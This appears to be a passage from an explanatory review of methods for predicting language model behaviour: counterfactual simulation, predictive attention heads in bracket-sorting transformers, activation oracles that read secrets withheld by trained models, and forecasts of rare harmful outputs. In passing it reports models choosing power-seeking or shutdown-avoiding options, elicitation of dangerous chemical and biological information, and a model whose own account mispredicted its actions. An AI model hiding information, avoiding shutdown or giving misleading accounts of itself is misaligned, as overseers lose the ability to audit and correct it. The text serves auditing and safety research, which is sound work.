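| Wording of the Harry Potter instruction | 97%, 92% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

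The team's explanation is that many parts of the internal state correlate with correct answers on familiar inputs, but only the parts the model uses to reach its answer still predict them reliably when the inputs change. The advantage is largest where researchers know the steps of the task. For the exam questions, they knew only how the model handles the multiple-choice format. For the Harry Potter instruction, the advantage over confidence is within the margin of error.

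Counterfactual simulation takes more computing than producing the answer. Copying the state into ten familiar questions, for example, takes about ten times as much. Researchers can use the method to detect possible errors even when nobody knows the right answer. It also needs no examples of wrong answers, which helps when errors are rare.

When errors are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct ones, as they do in forecasts of suicide. The test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, but answers in real use are not evenly split. Suppose a method catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 20% of right answers. If the model is right 96% of the time, 1,000 answers will produce 32 correct alarms and 192 false ones.

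### Signs that predict without causing

A part of a network may also help predict what the network will do without helping to produce that behaviour. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to sort strings of brackets into two classes. Two rules fitted the training data equally well. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones.

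The two rules disagree on the string "())(()". It has three opening and three closing brackets, so the counting rule accepts it. But two of its first three brackets are closing ones, so the nesting rule rejects it. The team left all such strings out of training and used them as the test.

Every model sorted at least 99% of familiar strings correctly. On new strings, 66 models always followed the counting rule, 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time, and another 18 followed neither rule and accepted any string that began with an opening bracket. Accuracy on familiar strings therefore did not help predict which rule a model would follow on new ones.

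To predict whether a model would follow the nesting rule on new strings, the team looked at its attention heads, which set how much weight the network gives to each position in the text. Some models had a head that distinguished positions where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones from the rest, even on familiar strings. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head followed the nesting rule on most new strings. About a third of the models that did so had no such head.

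A model's training settings could predict its behaviour even better than its heads did. When Li and colleagues predicted the rules followed by models they had held back, the heads gave an AUC-ROC of 0.85, while three training settings, including the number of layers, gave 0.95. But when they held back every model with a particular combination of settings, the score fell to 0.54 for the settings, close to guessing, and only to 0.73 for the heads. Looking inside was therefore most useful for models unlike those the team had already studied.

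The team then made every head give equal weight to all earlier positions, to see whether the heads were producing the rule. Their effect depended on what they did with the new strings:

- Violation-detecting heads gave more weight to the positions that broke the nesting rule. Without this pattern, models followed the rule less often, as one would expect if the heads supported it.
- Sign-matching heads gave more weight to the other positions. Without this pattern, models followed the rule *more* often, so these heads had been working against the rule that their presence predicted.

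This result depends on sorting the heads by their behaviour on the new strings. When the team sorted them by their behaviour on familiar strings, removing the pattern tended to weaken the nesting rule in both groups. About a quarter of the sign-matching heads switched to favouring violations on the new strings, which may explain the difference.

A second experiment used 79 larger models that turned English statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model that follows the sentence's grammatical structure produces "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while one that moves the first auxiliary verb produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" An attention head that focused on the main auxiliary predicted the correct form moderately well (AUC-ROC 0.76), but disabling it made almost no difference.

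So people can predict a model's behaviour from a reliable sign without knowing what causes it, just as they can predict behaviour by ascribing beliefs without describing the mechanism. Li and colleagues compare their approach to genetics, where studies have linked red hair to people's tolerance of painkillers. But they could discover the sign only because they had many models to compare, and a developer about to release a new model may have few others like it. A sign is also a poor guide to changing behaviour. For example, disabling the heads that match the sign to stop a model from following the nesting rule would make it follow the rule more closely.

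Huang and colleagues found instead that the parts of a model's internal state that causally affected its answers predicted best. But they were predicting individual answers from one model, while the bracket study predicted which general rule each of many models had learned. An attention head that slightly hinders a rule can still be evidence that training produced the rule, though it would be an odd way to judge whether a particular answer is right.

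### Putting internal states into words

Both studies needed researchers who already knew the possible rules. An activation oracle, which is meant to avoid this, is a language model trained to take in another model's activations (the numbers that make up its internal state) and answer questions about them in plain English. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained theirs on about a million examples. For a model with 8 billion weights, this took ten hours on one high-end graphics processor.

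The oracles were tested on models that other researchers had trained to withhold information. In one game, a model gives hints about a word without saying it. The oracle receives the model's activations, but none of its text, and has to name the word. It succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading internal states. In another test, the models had learned facts about invented people, such as their favourite food. Oracles for openly available models, given the activations produced by a person's name, correctly answered about 14% of the questions about that person, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35%.

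An oracle that is usually wrong could still be useful if its confidence ratings showed which answers to trust. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested four oracles on the secret-word game, with 6,000 trials for each method. The oracles named the word in 22 to 43% of trials, but they nearly always gave high confidence ratings. One wrote "100" almost every time, and another gave higher ratings on average when it was wrong than when it was right.

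Asking the same question 20 times and measuring how often the answers agreed was a much better guide, with an AUC-ROC between 0.72 and 0.89. Accuracy rose to between 53 and 65% when the researchers supplied a list of the 20 possible words and scored each one, so the oracles evidently had access to information that their written answers left out. Everyday prediction is also far easier with a short list of possible goals, but an auditor looking for an unknown aim has no such list. Torrielli and colleagues report that when Arya Jakkli and colleagues tried oracles on safety tasks in 2026, about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check.

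Even a correct answer about a model's activations, such as "the secret word is gold", describes only what they contain at one moment. To predict what the model will do next, an observer still has to reason from its knowledge and aims, as in belief-desire prediction.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Developers can also look for patterns in how often something happens, without asking why. A failure that occurs once in a million queries will probably not appear in a test of a thousand, but it will happen about once a day if users send a million such queries daily.

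Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each test query by estimating the probability that it produces the bad behaviour, even if it hasn't yet done so. They then look at how the highest probabilities grow as the number of queries rises. If *Q*(*n*) is the level that one query in *n* exceeds, they find that roughly

−log₁₀ *Q*(*n*) = *C* / *n*ᵏ

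where *C* and *k* are constants that they estimate from the ten riskiest test queries. Suppose the left-hand side is 6 for 100 queries, meaning a one-in-a-million chance of the behaviour, and 4 for 1,000 queries, meaning one in 10,000. Each tenfold increase in queries multiplies it by two-thirds. For 10,000 queries it will be about 2.67, or a chance of one in 464, and for 100,000 about 1.78, or one in 60.

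Researchers used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000 attempts to get dangerous chemical or biological information from models. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure 86% of the time. They also forecast how often a model answering multiple-choice questions would choose options such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown, though its answers may not match what it would do as an agent.

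Estimating the probability that a model gives a harmful answer can take thousands of runs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce this number by altering the model's activations to create an unsafe version. They sample answers from the unsafe version, then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one.

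Suppose the unsafe version gives harmful answers 10% of the time, and the original is a thousand times less likely to give each of them. About 50 of 500 samples from the unsafe version will be harmful, each with a weight of 1/1,000, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. If the 500 samples came from the original model instead, there would be a 95% chance that none were harmful. In tests, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method uses the model's internal state to reduce the number of samples needed, but doesn't explain how the model reaches an answer.

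Their results also show how misleading a single test run can be. Llama 3.1 8B's most likely output was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, but when they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For another model, Phi-4, one question about spreading xenophobia had about a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer, but the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings had a 19% chance.

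### Comparing the methods

No study has tested all these methods on the same task. The accuracy figures in the table come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Measured accuracy | Data | Computation | New conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascribing beliefs | 0.8 to 0.95 of pairs in the right order, for strong models' stated decisions | One or a few answers | One or a few runs | Worked for new subjects and wordings, but Mythos 5's own account gave wrong predictions about its actions |
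| Test runs with forecasts | Within a factor of ten in 86% of misuse forecasts | Hundreds of queries or more | Often many runs per query | More queries of the same kind |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.77 to over 0.99 of pairs in the right order, in the four changed tasks above | Correct answers and a known method for the task | A search, then several runs per answer | Changed details in a known task |
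| Activation oracles | 22 to 43% of secret words, without a list | Activations and about a million training examples | Hours of training, then one run or more per question | Models with secrets unlike anything in the oracle's training, but with many errors |

A company can use a forecast to estimate how often a failure will happen, but not to identify which conversation will go wrong. Counterfactual simulation can flag a particular answer, but only for a task that researchers have already analysed. Ascribing beliefs is the only one of the four methods that an ordinary user can apply to an unfamiliar situation in a few seconds. The internal methods require access to the weights, or at least the activations, which companies usually keep private for their leading models.

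The third premise therefore needs changing for AI systems. Exact prediction takes little effort when the input is known, but it is impossible for every input that might arise. For predictions that cover many inputs but not all, most of the effort goes into the research needed to find a pattern. Developers can reuse that pattern each time the model runs, so a finer method may be worth the effort for a model that answers millions of questions.

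### From narrow tasks to working agents

The bracket models had at most 153,000 weights, and the researchers knew both rules before they looked inside. Llama 3 8B is far larger, but its tasks had short answers that were either right or wrong. The work of an agent that runs for hours can't be checked against answers like these. To predict what such an agent will do, researchers would need to know which internal variables represent an aim such as finishing the task, and whether these stay the same while the agent reads new files and responds to its own earlier actions.

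Forecasts have a similar problem. The rare-failure studies used single questions and answers, and Angell and colleagues left out models that reason at length before answering. They suggest extending their method to long conversations by simulating the user's replies, but the result would then depend on how realistic the simulation is. An agent also changes its surroundings, so one unusual action can lead to situations unlike any of the test queries. Jones and colleagues assume that queries in use come from the same source as the test queries, and did not study what happens when they don't.

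Some narrower uses seem feasible. Huang and colleagues suggest that their method could check text that refers to structured records, and an agent's work often includes routine steps with a known structure, such as copying a figure from a database into a report. For less routine decisions, a developer can ascribe a belief or aim to the agent, then test that ascription by rerunning the recorded work with altered evidence, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. An oracle's answer could suggest what to test, but it is currently too unreliable to replace the test.
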